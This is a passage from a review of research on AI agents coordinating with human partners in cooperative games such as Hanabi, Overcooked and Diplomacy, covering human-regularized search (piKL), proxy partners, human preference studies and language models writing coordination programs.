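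Jacob and colleagues note, however, that the weakest versions of Maia seem to beat the players they imitate, because always choosing the most common move averages out individual mistakes. A clone may therefore play too poorly to stand in for a strong player and make too few mistakes to stand in for a beginner.

The other weakness appears when an agent trains with the clone. Suppose the agent tries a hint that nobody gave in the recordings, and the clone replies with a good move by accident. The move earns points, so training makes the hint more common, but a person who receives it will be puzzled. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, warn that people may then abandon their usual way of playing, or quit because their partner seems to make no sense.

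In one experiment, a clone of human Hanabi players averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. An agent trained to score as well as possible with this clone, called a best response, averaged 23.19 with it, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent was exploiting the clone's imperfections. Dizdarević and colleagues found that a best response also plays less like a human than the clone does. Their clone chose the same move as the person in 46% of recorded positions, while the agent trained with it did so in only 25%. A good partner doesn't have to copy people, but people will find its moves harder to interpret if it rarely does what they would do.

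### Weighing value against human habit

Jacob and colleagues' remedy, piKL, makes an agent pay a price for moves that people seldom make. It needs two numbers for each action $a$: the probability $\pi(a)$ that a clone would choose it, and an estimate $Q(a)$ of the score it leads to. The agent then chooses with probability

$$P(a) \propto \pi(a) \cdot \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. This choice maximizes the expected score minus a penalty:

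$$\sum_a P(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a) \ln\frac{P(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the method the last two letters of its name. It is zero when the agent plays exactly like the clone and grows as the agent favours moves that the clone would rarely make. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the divergence gets. A very large $\lambda$ makes the agent play like the clone, and a very small one makes it play only for points.

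Take a player with two possible hints. People give the usual one 90% of the time and the unusual one 10% of the time, but the unusual one leads to a higher score. The chance that piKL gives the unusual hint depends on how much higher:

| $\lambda$ | Unusual hint worth 0.5 points more | Unusual hint worth 5 points more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.3% | almost 100% |

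With $\lambda$ at 1, the agent mostly ignores a gain of half a point, which may only reflect a quirk of the clone, but takes a gain of five. The two hints are equally likely when the unusual one is worth $\lambda \ln 9$ more, or about 2.2 points. In cooperative games, researchers usually have the agent always take the action with the highest $P(a)$, so it switches to the unusual hint once the gain exceeds about 2.2 points.

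Jacob and colleagues found that in chess and Go, adding a moderate amount of looking ahead to a model that imitates people made it both stronger and better at predicting human moves. In chess, the Maia model for players rated 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves by itself and 54.3% when combined with a search that stayed close to its predictions. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the combined program won more than 90% of its games against the imitation model alone and still predicted human moves more accurately. Search probably improved the predictions because the people were looking ahead too.

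### Hanabi with 56 testers

Hu and colleagues used this idea three times in one agent, piKL3. They started with about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, without removing those of weak players. The average score in these games was 15.88.

1. They trained a clone and let it look ahead with piKL, using values of $\lambda$ around 1, 2, 5 and 10 to imitate players of different strength. It played 250,000 new games, and a second model learned from those. With its own copy, this model scored between 21.8 and 22.7 depending on $\lambda$, compared with 19.72 for the first clone.
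2. They trained a best response to the second model, with a small penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) for moves that people rarely make. At that price, a hint that people give one time in ten has to be worth only about 0.2 points more than one they give nine times in ten.
3. During real games, the agent looked ahead again. This time the penalty was large ($\lambda = 2$) and applied to departures from the agent's own trained policy, so looking ahead changed its move mainly when that move seemed likely to cost several points. This step was meant for positions that never came up in training.

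The main comparison was with a plain best response to the first clone. In the first experiment, 56 people of very different skill each played with a human expert, the plain best response and piKL3, in random order. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players couldn't chat and didn't know who their partner was, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't give them away. A team that lost all its lives scored zero. The table gives average scores and standard errors.

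| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

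Both agents had higher averages than the human experts, but the margins are only a little larger than the standard errors, so the overall lead could be chance. The scores by skill level are more informative, and they show that a strong human player isn't automatically a good partner for strangers either. Experts averaged 23.14 with each other, far more than with either agent, but only 9.12 with beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions and recognise them quickly in each other. Beginners don't know these conventions, and the agents had learned from a website with many beginners.

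The experiment doesn't show that piKL3 was better than the plain best response. Its lead of 0.45 points per game amounts to 25 points over 56 games, and 20 of those came from a single newcomer's game. Without the two newcomers, both agents average 17.4. Among beginners and intermediate players, the plain best response was slightly ahead.

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to be most useful with strong players, so they ran a second experiment with experts only. Each expert alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knew which agent was playing and earned 60 cents a point. Teams averaged 22.23 ± 0.52 points in 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 ± 0.59 in 111 games with the plain best response. They reached the perfect score of 25 in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% of games with the plain best response.

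The p-values were 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games, so neither difference meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Judging by the standard errors, these are one-sided values, which count only differences in piKL3's favour. Two-sided tests would give roughly 0.19 and 0.11. Games by the same expert also aren't independent. Still, the differences are in the predicted direction and fit the experts' scores in the first experiment. But there was no money to test the three steps separately, so even if piKL3 is better, nobody knows which step is responsible.

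The experiments also don't show how much the human data contributed, because both agents used it. Hu and colleagues mention that agents trained without human data scored around 16 with a similar clone, while their own agents scored about 23. However, their own agents had an advantage because they had practised with clones of the same kind.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy offers a cleaner comparison between agents with and without human data. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version used here, players can't talk, so they have to guess each other's plans to cooperate. If nobody wins, a player with $C$ centres receives a share of the score proportional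 to $C^2$. The shares add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. They first trained it on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which uses the same map and almost the same rules as the full game. In this version, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it at least 85% of the time. As with KataGo, self-play had produced an agent that beats people without reaching a minimax policy.

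They then trained DORA for the full game. The test partners included SearchBot, an older program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead:

| One player of this kind | Six players of this kind | Average score of the one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

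DORA was slightly below average among human-like players, but a human-like player did very badly among six DORAs. So did a DORA from one training run among six from another. Going from two players to seven, with the same map and much the same training method, turned a superhuman agent into a mediocre one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the full game is also larger and harder to learn. But separate conventions explain the poor result between training runs, and the larger game doesn't.

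Bakhtin and colleagues got a different result when they started self-play from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to suggest moves. This agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. So self-play can make an agent much stronger without moving it far from human conventions, provided something keeps it close to them.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a piKL penalty to keep self-play close to human play. On every turn, each simulated player weighs the value of its orders against how likely a person would be to give them. Each player draws its $\lambda$, the weight on human-likeness, at random, so some play very much like people and others put more weight on points. The finished agent, Diplodocus, models the other players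 as this mixture but uses a low $\lambda$ itself. Its two versions, High and Low, are named after the lower of the two $\lambda$ values used in training.

The researchers tested both versions, along with DORA and a plain best response to a clone, in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which. The researchers also tested the agents in games with other programs, most of which were built from human data. The table's last column ranks the agents among the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five games.

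| Agent | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

With people, each average comes from 50 games and has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its 4-point lead over the plain best response could easily be. This is the same pattern as in Hanabi. Human data clearly helped, but the extra benefit of the piKL penalty over practising with a clone is uncertain in games with people. That benefit was much clearer in games among programs, where the standard error was only 1 point.

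Three expert players also judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. The agent that was a best response to a clone offered support in every direction, often senselessly, which may have been a habit that had worked on its clone. Two experts rated Diplodocus-Low's cooperation as good or fairly good and the third rated it as poor, perhaps because each saw different games.

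Diplomacy players don't share a payoff, and they can score well through a well-timed betrayal as well as through an alliance. Diplomacy results are weaker evidence about pure teamwork than Hanabi results, but they show that self-play conventions can cause trouble even in a game with a single winner.

### A shared test with hidden partners

Each of these projects used its own recordings and its own clones, so other researchers couldn't repeat the tests. Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge in 2025 to fix this for Hanabi. They collected 147,621 games from hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three, but released only 3,079 to encourage methods that need little human data. Entrants must register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games with the hidden proxies.

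Plain clones lose many games outright, so the researchers made the proxies by training clones further through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the original clone. In the two-player game, this cut the share of games with a score of zero from 11% and 18% to 0.1% or less. In the three-player game, where the clones had lost all their lives in 66% and 76% of games, the share fell below 0.4%. Without the penalty, the agents drifted away from human conventions and no longer cooperated well with the clones they had started from.

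The first results include several methods from earlier sections. The clones in the rows marked "Released games" learned from 1,000 games for each game size.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
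| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

The small clone played very badly, averaging 2.12, yet an agent that had practised with it scored 19.41, compared with 10.16 for self-play alone. A practice partner apparently doesn't have to play well to teach an agent something about human conventions. But off-belief learning scored even higher without any human games, so the available methods were not making good use of small collections of human games. Fictitious Co-Play, which had worked well in Overcooked, scored far lower, although its pool contained 144 partners from 36 training runs. That many runs may cover most ways of cooking soup in Overcooked but only a few of the possible codes in Hanabi.

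More data helped the best response a lot, especially with three players. In the two-player game it scored 22.59, almost as high as the 22.76 that the proxies score with each other. Some of that success comes from the test itself, because the practice partner and the hidden proxies learned from the same recordings. Chirra and colleagues have since reached 21.75 with a hybrid of self-play and code written by a language model, and they measured 19.70 for off-belief agents of the same level.

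### What the recordings cost

Most of the large collections were by-products of websites where people play for fun. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, assembled more than 150,000 human games of Diplomacy, and the Maia models learned from roughly 10 million chess games each. If a game of Hanabi takes 15 minutes, producing 240,000 two-player games on purpose would take about 120,000 hours of people's time. A new cooperative task has no archive of human games, and Hu and colleagues name the need for large amounts of data as the main limitation of piKL3. Their 250,000 extra games also took a lot of computing power, occupying 500 graphics processors for 42 hours.

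Hand-coded knowledge can replace some of the human data. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, built a Hanabi agent from just 376 of his own decisions. The agent scores each move by weighing twelve factors, such as the chance that a card is playable or whether a hint singles out one card. He first adjusted the weights until the agent matched his move in 64% of those decisions. He then adjusted a second copy to score well when playing with the first.

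In a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents they had never played with before. Kantack's agent had the highest average score, 16.5, which was four points more than an off-belief agent's. So few decisions were enough because the factors already contained much of what players know about the game, including the convention that a hint pointing to one card means "play it". Somebody has to work out such factors again for every new game. The off-belief agent did poorly in this contest, although agents of that type had done well with the challenge's proxies.

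### Can a proxy replace people in tests?

The evidence that the challenge's proxies resemble people comes from recorded games. The proxies predict 63% of people's moves in games kept out of training. When a token is available, they give hints 45% to 48% of the time, compared with 47% for people. They also have about as much information about the cards they play as people do.

These checks don't measure how a proxy reacts to an agent that plays strangely, which is what matters most in a test. The recordings show people playing together, mostly with partners who know the same conventions. A person who gets a baffling hint might ignore it, play more cautiously or work out the partner's habit after a few rounds. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that their proxies take the whole game so far into account, so they can respond to an unfamiliar convention. It is unknown whether they respond as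 a person would, and the researchers say that the ultimate validation requires games with people.

Few researchers have checked predictions of this kind. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) examined 113 works on systems that model other agents or their surroundings. In only nine did the main evaluation measure how real people responded to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter. Only two of those nine compared the responses with a forecast made from information available beforehand, and they concerned tutoring and trust in robots. The audit covered only a sample of the field, so other such tests may exist. Carroll and colleagues' experiment did score predictions of human actions, but those predictions depended only on the state of the game and not on what the agent was about to do.

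A proxy also represents particular people, here hanab.live players, who share a published set of conventions. The two-player games in the challenge averaged 23.09 points, compared with 15.88 for the BoardGameArena games. An agent that suits one group may be a poor partner for the other. Changing the proxy can matter even more. The off-belief agents scored well with the challenge's bots but badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their own results as evidence of effective coordination with people.

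Where researchers have tested the same agents with both programs and people, the tests with programs have predicted large differences fairly well but small ones poorly. In Diplomacy, the two versions of Diplodocus came first in both tests, followed by the best response to a clone and then DORA. But the best response trailed Diplodocus by about 10 percentage points among programs and by 3 or 4 among people. In the first Overcooked experiment, the human-aware agent's lead also shrank when people replaced the test model. In Hanabi, the plain best response scored 23.19 with its clone, 21.21 with experts and 16.73 with the mixed group of testers. Tests with programs can therefore weed out agents that cope very badly with human conventions, but a lead of a point or two near the top of a leaderboard means little until people have played with the agents.

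*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly how well rankings from simulated partners carry over to people. It describes a planned study in which 100 participants will play alone and with four types of agent, partly to see whether the ranking holds for people. A smaller experiment could test a Hanabi proxy more directly. At a chosen point in a game, a program would pick one of two hints at random, record the proxy's prediction of the partner's response, and then give the hint to a person. If the proxy were right about ordinary hints and wrong about strange ones, its scores would be least reliable for the self-play agents that researchers most need to test.

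## Do people want these agents as teammates?

A team's score doesn't reliably predict whether a person would choose to play with the same agent again. In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people scored about as well in Hanabi with a learned agent as with a hand-written program, yet strongly preferred the program. In several other studies, though, people preferred the agent they scored best with.

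### Similar scores, different opinions

Siu and colleagues picked two of the strongest Hanabi agents of the time. One learned through Other-Play, which shuffles the colours to discourage private codes. The other, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules, including some common human conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to like it more, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

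Twenty-nine adults played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They weren't told which agent they had, and the order varied between players. After each game, players rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = .709), but opinions did. People favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and found it more reliable. They also thought it understood the game better and was the better Hanabi player, although the scores gave little support for that.

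The remaining question was which agent demanded more mental effort, and the answers were split. Some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on it. One player no longer saw the point of giving hints because the agent kept ignoring them.

A few players preferred SmartBot even though they scored far more with the other agent. The table gives four players' total scores over three games, out of a possible 75. In the last column, 7 is the strongest preference for SmartBot.

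| Player | With Other-Play | With SmartBot | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |

These striking cases aren't typical. Another player scored 57 points more with SmartBot, the largest difference in the study. With scores that vary this much and only 87 games per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two. The result shows only that any difference in score was too small or too irregular to detect, not that the agents were equally good partners.

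Siu and colleagues counted 19 of the players as experts, based on self-reported experience. Experts and novices gave SmartBot similar ratings, but experts rated the Other-Play agent lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, experts also gave up on the Other-Play agent more often.

### Legibility and predictability

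Siu and colleagues explain the dislike with two ideas from research on robots. An agent is legible if its actions reveal what it is trying to do, and predictable if its actions match what its partner expects.

Suppose a person uses a hint to point out a card that can be played at once, and expects the agent to play it. If the agent discards it instead, the move is unpredictable, and if the person can't work out why, it is also illegible. A move can be predictable and still be illegible. If an agent always discards its oldest card after a blue hint, its partner can predict the discard after noticing the habit, but may still not know the reason for it.

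Other-Play prepares an agent for partners that were trained in a similar way, but people usually learn Hanabi by agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing what went wrong afterwards. Other-Play also allows some private codes, which a person could only decipher by watching the agent for a long time. Players had little chance to do so in three games with no discussion.

Experts may find these agents harder to play with than novices do, because novices have fewer expectations about what a partner's moves mean. Siu and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's theory that experts decide quickly by recognising situations they have met before. Much of that knowledge is useless with a partner whose moves don't have their usual meaning.

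The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly, because it didn't compare versions of an agent that differed only in legibility. The survey measured predictability by asking about reliability, but a teammate can be predictable and still play badly. Siu and colleagues also point out that experience was significantly correlated with score for SmartBot but not for Other-Play, the learned agent. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too close to show that experience was less useful with Other-Play.

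Researchers can also use the moves in a game to study how well partners read each other. Fukushima and colleagues applied their measure, the gap between predicted and actual failed plays, to 2,040 Hanabi games that people played with three kinds of AI partner. People scored highest with one partner, averaging 12.1, but a different partner had the largest gap. So even a measure based on play rather than a survey can rank partners differently from the score.

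Moves that people don't understand cause less trouble in competitive games. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, commentators took its 37th move for a mistake, but later analysis showed that it was excellent. The move could work without anyone understanding it. But in Hanabi, a partner who mistakes a good move for a blunder may respond badly to it and start to ignore the agent's hints.

Hanabi probably makes this problem look larger than it would be in many other games, because players communicate through almost every move. The study covered only Hanabi and two agents, and most of its players were experienced, so it can't show that people dislike learned agents in general.

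### When the best scorer is also the favourite

In the Overcooked study by Strouse and colleagues, people preferred the agent that also scored best. After every two games, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred, and by how much. They favoured the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had trained with a varied pool of frozen partners, over every other type:

- Self-play (p < .001)
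- The version trained without unfinished partners (p = .003)
- Population play (p = .011)
- The human-aware agent (p = .047)

The preference over the human-aware agent was only just significant, although the difference in score was clear. There were also fewer preference ratings than games, so differences in preference were harder to detect. People sometimes preferred another agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the cooks can't collide and being good at getting out of the way helps less.

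In this study, teams with the human-aware agent and teams with the population-play agent delivered similar numbers of dishes, but people significantly preferred the human-aware agent (p = .003). Training with a model of people may have made it more pleasant to work with, though the experiment didn't test why people preferred it.

Newer studies comparing learned agents have also found that people prefer the ones that score higher. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents. The one built to predict its partner's intentions averaged 476 points, against 370 and 356 for the others, and 48 people ranked it first. People generally rated Sheng and Paleja's steering agent well on fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work, though human teammates remained hard to match. In Zhang and colleagues' test with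 varied kitchens, the top-scoring agent also got the best ratings.

These agents led by a clear margin in at least some of the tests. In the 2021 Hanabi study, neither agent had a clear lead, so other qualities could more easily determine which one people preferred. People may also want things that the score doesn't measure. A player who has started a tomato soup probably wouldn't want a partner to add onions, as the Fictitious Co-Play agent did in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Players of *Honor of Kings* preferred the agent that helped them reach their personal goals, although its teams won slightly less often.

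### Can researchers predict which agents people will like?

Asking people is slow, so it would help to predict their opinions from how an agent plays with other programs. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tried this with eight Hanabi agents and 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, again without knowing which they had. The researchers left out the first game with each agent and added up six answers about trust, understanding and teamwork for a rating of up to about 35 points.

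They then checked how closely this rating followed various measures. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. One of the eight agents moved at random, and almost everybody disliked it, so the table also gives the results without it.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score in games with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
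| Score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Without the random agent, the score in games with people accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared), so a person's score is a poor guide to how that person will rate the agent. Each agent's average score and average rating agreed more closely. The three off-belief agents got some of the highest ratings, and people scored more with them than with the Other-Play agent. People rated the Other-Play agent poorly, even though it had the best score of the eight with other kinds of AI.

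The variety of an agent's actions seems to predict people's preferences better than the score does, but the number of participants makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each agent has only one value for variety, so without the random agent, the correlation is based on seven data points. Three of those are the off-belief agents, which have the most varied actions of the seven. People may have liked them for another reason, such as hints that mean what they appear to mean. The random agent's actions were even more varied, so variety alone would be a poor training goal.

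The evidence that obvious mistakes put people off is more direct. Players could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after an agent played a card, 43% of the time the hints had already shown that card to be unplayable. Such plays made up only about 1% of most agents' moves in games between agents. Discarding a card known to be playable also went with lower ratings. Siu and colleagues estimate that one more such discard per hundred moves would lower the rating by nine points. That estimate extends well beyond the data, because no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves.

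This time, SmartBot and the Other-Play agent got similar ratings, whereas players in 2021 had strongly preferred SmartBot overall. This may be partly because the later players had less experience. Only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, while most of the 2021 players called themselves experienced. Novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents about equally. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because the later study asked people to rate each agent after playing with it, and most people didn't play with both.

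Researchers have also worked on better questionnaires. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as whether it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the feeling of being a team and what each partner contributed. Answers run from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

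In their Hanabi study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a learned agent called Rainbow. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating | Human partner | Piers (rules) | Rainbow (learned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
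| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

People rated Piers almost as highly as the human partner, and the difference on the teaming scale as a whole wasn't statistically significant. They rated Rainbow far below both. People rated their own contribution about equally high whoever they played with, and those who thought Rainbow less competent tended to rate themselves higher. Players may therefore blame their partner for a failure even when both contributed to it.

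Before filling in the questionnaires, the students learned whether their partner had been a person or a program. This could have affected the comparison with the human partner, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two programs. Rainbow hadn't learned by self-play either. It had trained with Piers, so its poor ratings show how people react to an agent that has adapted to a single partner of any kind. Attig and colleagues left the comparison of ratings with game scores to later work, so their study can't show whether people would have preferred Piers if the scores had been equal.

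### Who does the adapting?

Unlike agents with fixed policies, people learn from one game to the next. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose by an estimated 5.3 points from the first set of three games to the second (p = .009), and by an estimated 3.0 points per game within a set (p = .061). Siu and colleagues interpret this as people adapting their play. The agent changed between the sets, so the first increase can't come from getting used to one partner and more likely reflects practice with the game. The increase within a set is better evidence of adaptation to the agent, but it also includes the effect of general practice and just missed the usual threshold for significance.

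McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, followed people for longer. In the Cramped Room kitchen of Overcooked, 23 people each played 20 games with the same self-play agent, and 18 pairs of people played 20 games together. The pairs of people improved steadily, but the teams with an agent showed no significant change and delivered far fewer dishes than the 7.5 per game that the agent delivered with a copy of itself.

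Although the score stayed flat, people made a growing share of the deliveries themselves over the 20 games. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people kept learning, but that this barely affected the score because the agent could do most of the work alone. People may also have preferred delivering soup to fetching onions, especially as they earned a three-cent bonus per dish. The researchers present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive study, and they didn't measure whether the new division of labour made the task easier for either partner.

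An inflexible agent can also look flexible when its human teammate adapts to it. In the earlier example of two players who have to pass each other ten times, a team averages 9.5 points if one player never changes sides and the other starts on a random side and switches after a collision. The score is the same whether the agent or the person switches, so it doesn't indicate which one adapted.

An agent that always passes on the right could be tested with a fixed model of a person, like those Carroll and colleagues used. If the model always passed on the left, the team would score nothing. The test would reveal the agent's fault but exaggerate its effect, because a person could work around it. The score with a person understates the effect for the same reason.

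Researchers could find out who adapted by looking at the first few games separately and counting how often each player gives way. They could also let a person practise with one agent, then swap in another trained separately by the same method. If the score fell, the person had probably been relying on the first agent's habits.

People don't always adapt in helpful ways, though. A Hanabi player may, for example, stop giving hints because the agent ignores them. Siu and colleagues warn that agents trained on records of human games probably don't learn how people behave after losing trust in a partner. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory hoped that an agent that could explain a strange move afterwards would keep its teammates' trust, even if it didn't change how it played.

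People don't always mind adapting to a partner. One of Strouse and colleagues' participants found it most efficient when a partner picked a role and stuck to it, which left the other role free. Another complained that some partners were too chaotic to adapt to. An agent with fixed habits can be a good teammate if a person can work out those habits quickly.

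## Do language models have the same weakness?

When people first play together, they already know things that a self-play agent doesn't, such as which meeting place stands out or what players usually mean by a hint. Much of that knowledge is written down, and language models learn by predicting huge amounts of human text. But the models in an earlier study often failed with unfamiliar partners in much the same way as self-play agents. The strongest models of late 2026 do far better at writing game-playing programs when told to prepare for strangers. The evidence for this so far comes from games with other programs, not people.

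### What text can and cannot supply

A language model can learn H-Group's conventions for Hanabi, which aren't in the game's rules, because the group publishes them on a website. Words can also make a choice stand out. If one of ten equal levers is marked with an arrow, two strangers who can read the description may both pick it.

However, more than one option can stand out, and models may then make different but sensible choices. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tried a game in which one lever paid the most, 1.01 points, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

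A player can also know a convention without knowing whether its partner is using it. In a small version of Hanabi, models often failed because the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card is worth playing, a rule from human play that the player giving the hint hadn't followed.

### Choosing moves and writing programs

Researchers use language models in these games in two ways. The model can choose each move from a description of the game and what its player has seen so far, or it can write a program beforehand that plays the game without further help from the model. A program is faster and easier to inspect, but it can adapt to a partner only in ways its code allows.

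Early language-model systems mostly scored modestly at Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues cite two-player scores of 13.33 for a 2025 system by Agashe and colleagues and 17.5 for a 2026 system by Ramesh and colleagues. Both systems relied on specially designed software around the model, which an agent built by someone else probably wouldn't have.

Hayler and colleagues used simpler set-ups and nine small games. They told the models that their partners would be independent agents and asked them to prepare for that. One test was the cat-and-dog game. A player can show Bob the animal, which guarantees 5 points, or signal with the light, which earns 10 only if both players give the light the same meaning.

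In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice. It wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was better, then chose "on" for cat to avoid the penalty for showing the animal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite meaning the natural convention. Gemini did well with a copy of itself because it always made the same choice, as a self-play agent would. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose to show the animal.

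The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. Performance got worse, though it should have improved if each model had a consistent idea of the natural convention. GPT-5.2 went from showing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%. It usually turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

Programs were even more prone to arbitrary conventions, and many relied on alphabetical order. Some matched "on" with cat, which comes before dog alphabetically. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. In German the order is reversed, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

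Alphabetical order does sometimes help programs coordinate. In a tiny version of Hanabi, programs from separate runs nearly always matched because they paired A with 1 and C with 2. Methods that can't use such labels choose a safer option that scores lower. In another version, the best strategy was the reverse pairing, and scores were lower because some programs preferred alphabetical order.

Hayler and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid any signal or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. This reduced GPT-5.2's failure rate in five of the nine games when the model chose each move. But the instruction discouraged models from working out a convention during a game when they could, so they kept taking the safe option.

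### Programs written for unknown partners

In their November 2026 study, Chirra and colleagues returned to program-writing with newer models and gave them time to revise their work. Each run went as follows:

1. The model started in a fresh workspace with a description of the game and a template program. It had no access to the internet, the game's source code or the results of other runs.
2. The instructions asked for a program that would score well with independently written partners, and warned against private conventions. The wording differed between runs, so programs couldn't match just because their prompts were identical.
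3. For up to two hours, the model wrote a program, tested it in games with its own copy and revised it.
4. The model chose the version it considered most likely to do well with strangers.

The researchers did this six times for each model and game, then paired the resulting programs. The table shows the average scores in Overcooked V2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Kitchen | Astra, own copy | Astra, other runs | Fable, own copy | Fable, other runs |
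| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demo Cook, simple | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |

The improvement over earlier methods is most striking in the two Test-Time kitchens, where players must work out a code during the game. No earlier method in the comparison averaged more than 23 there with partners from other runs.

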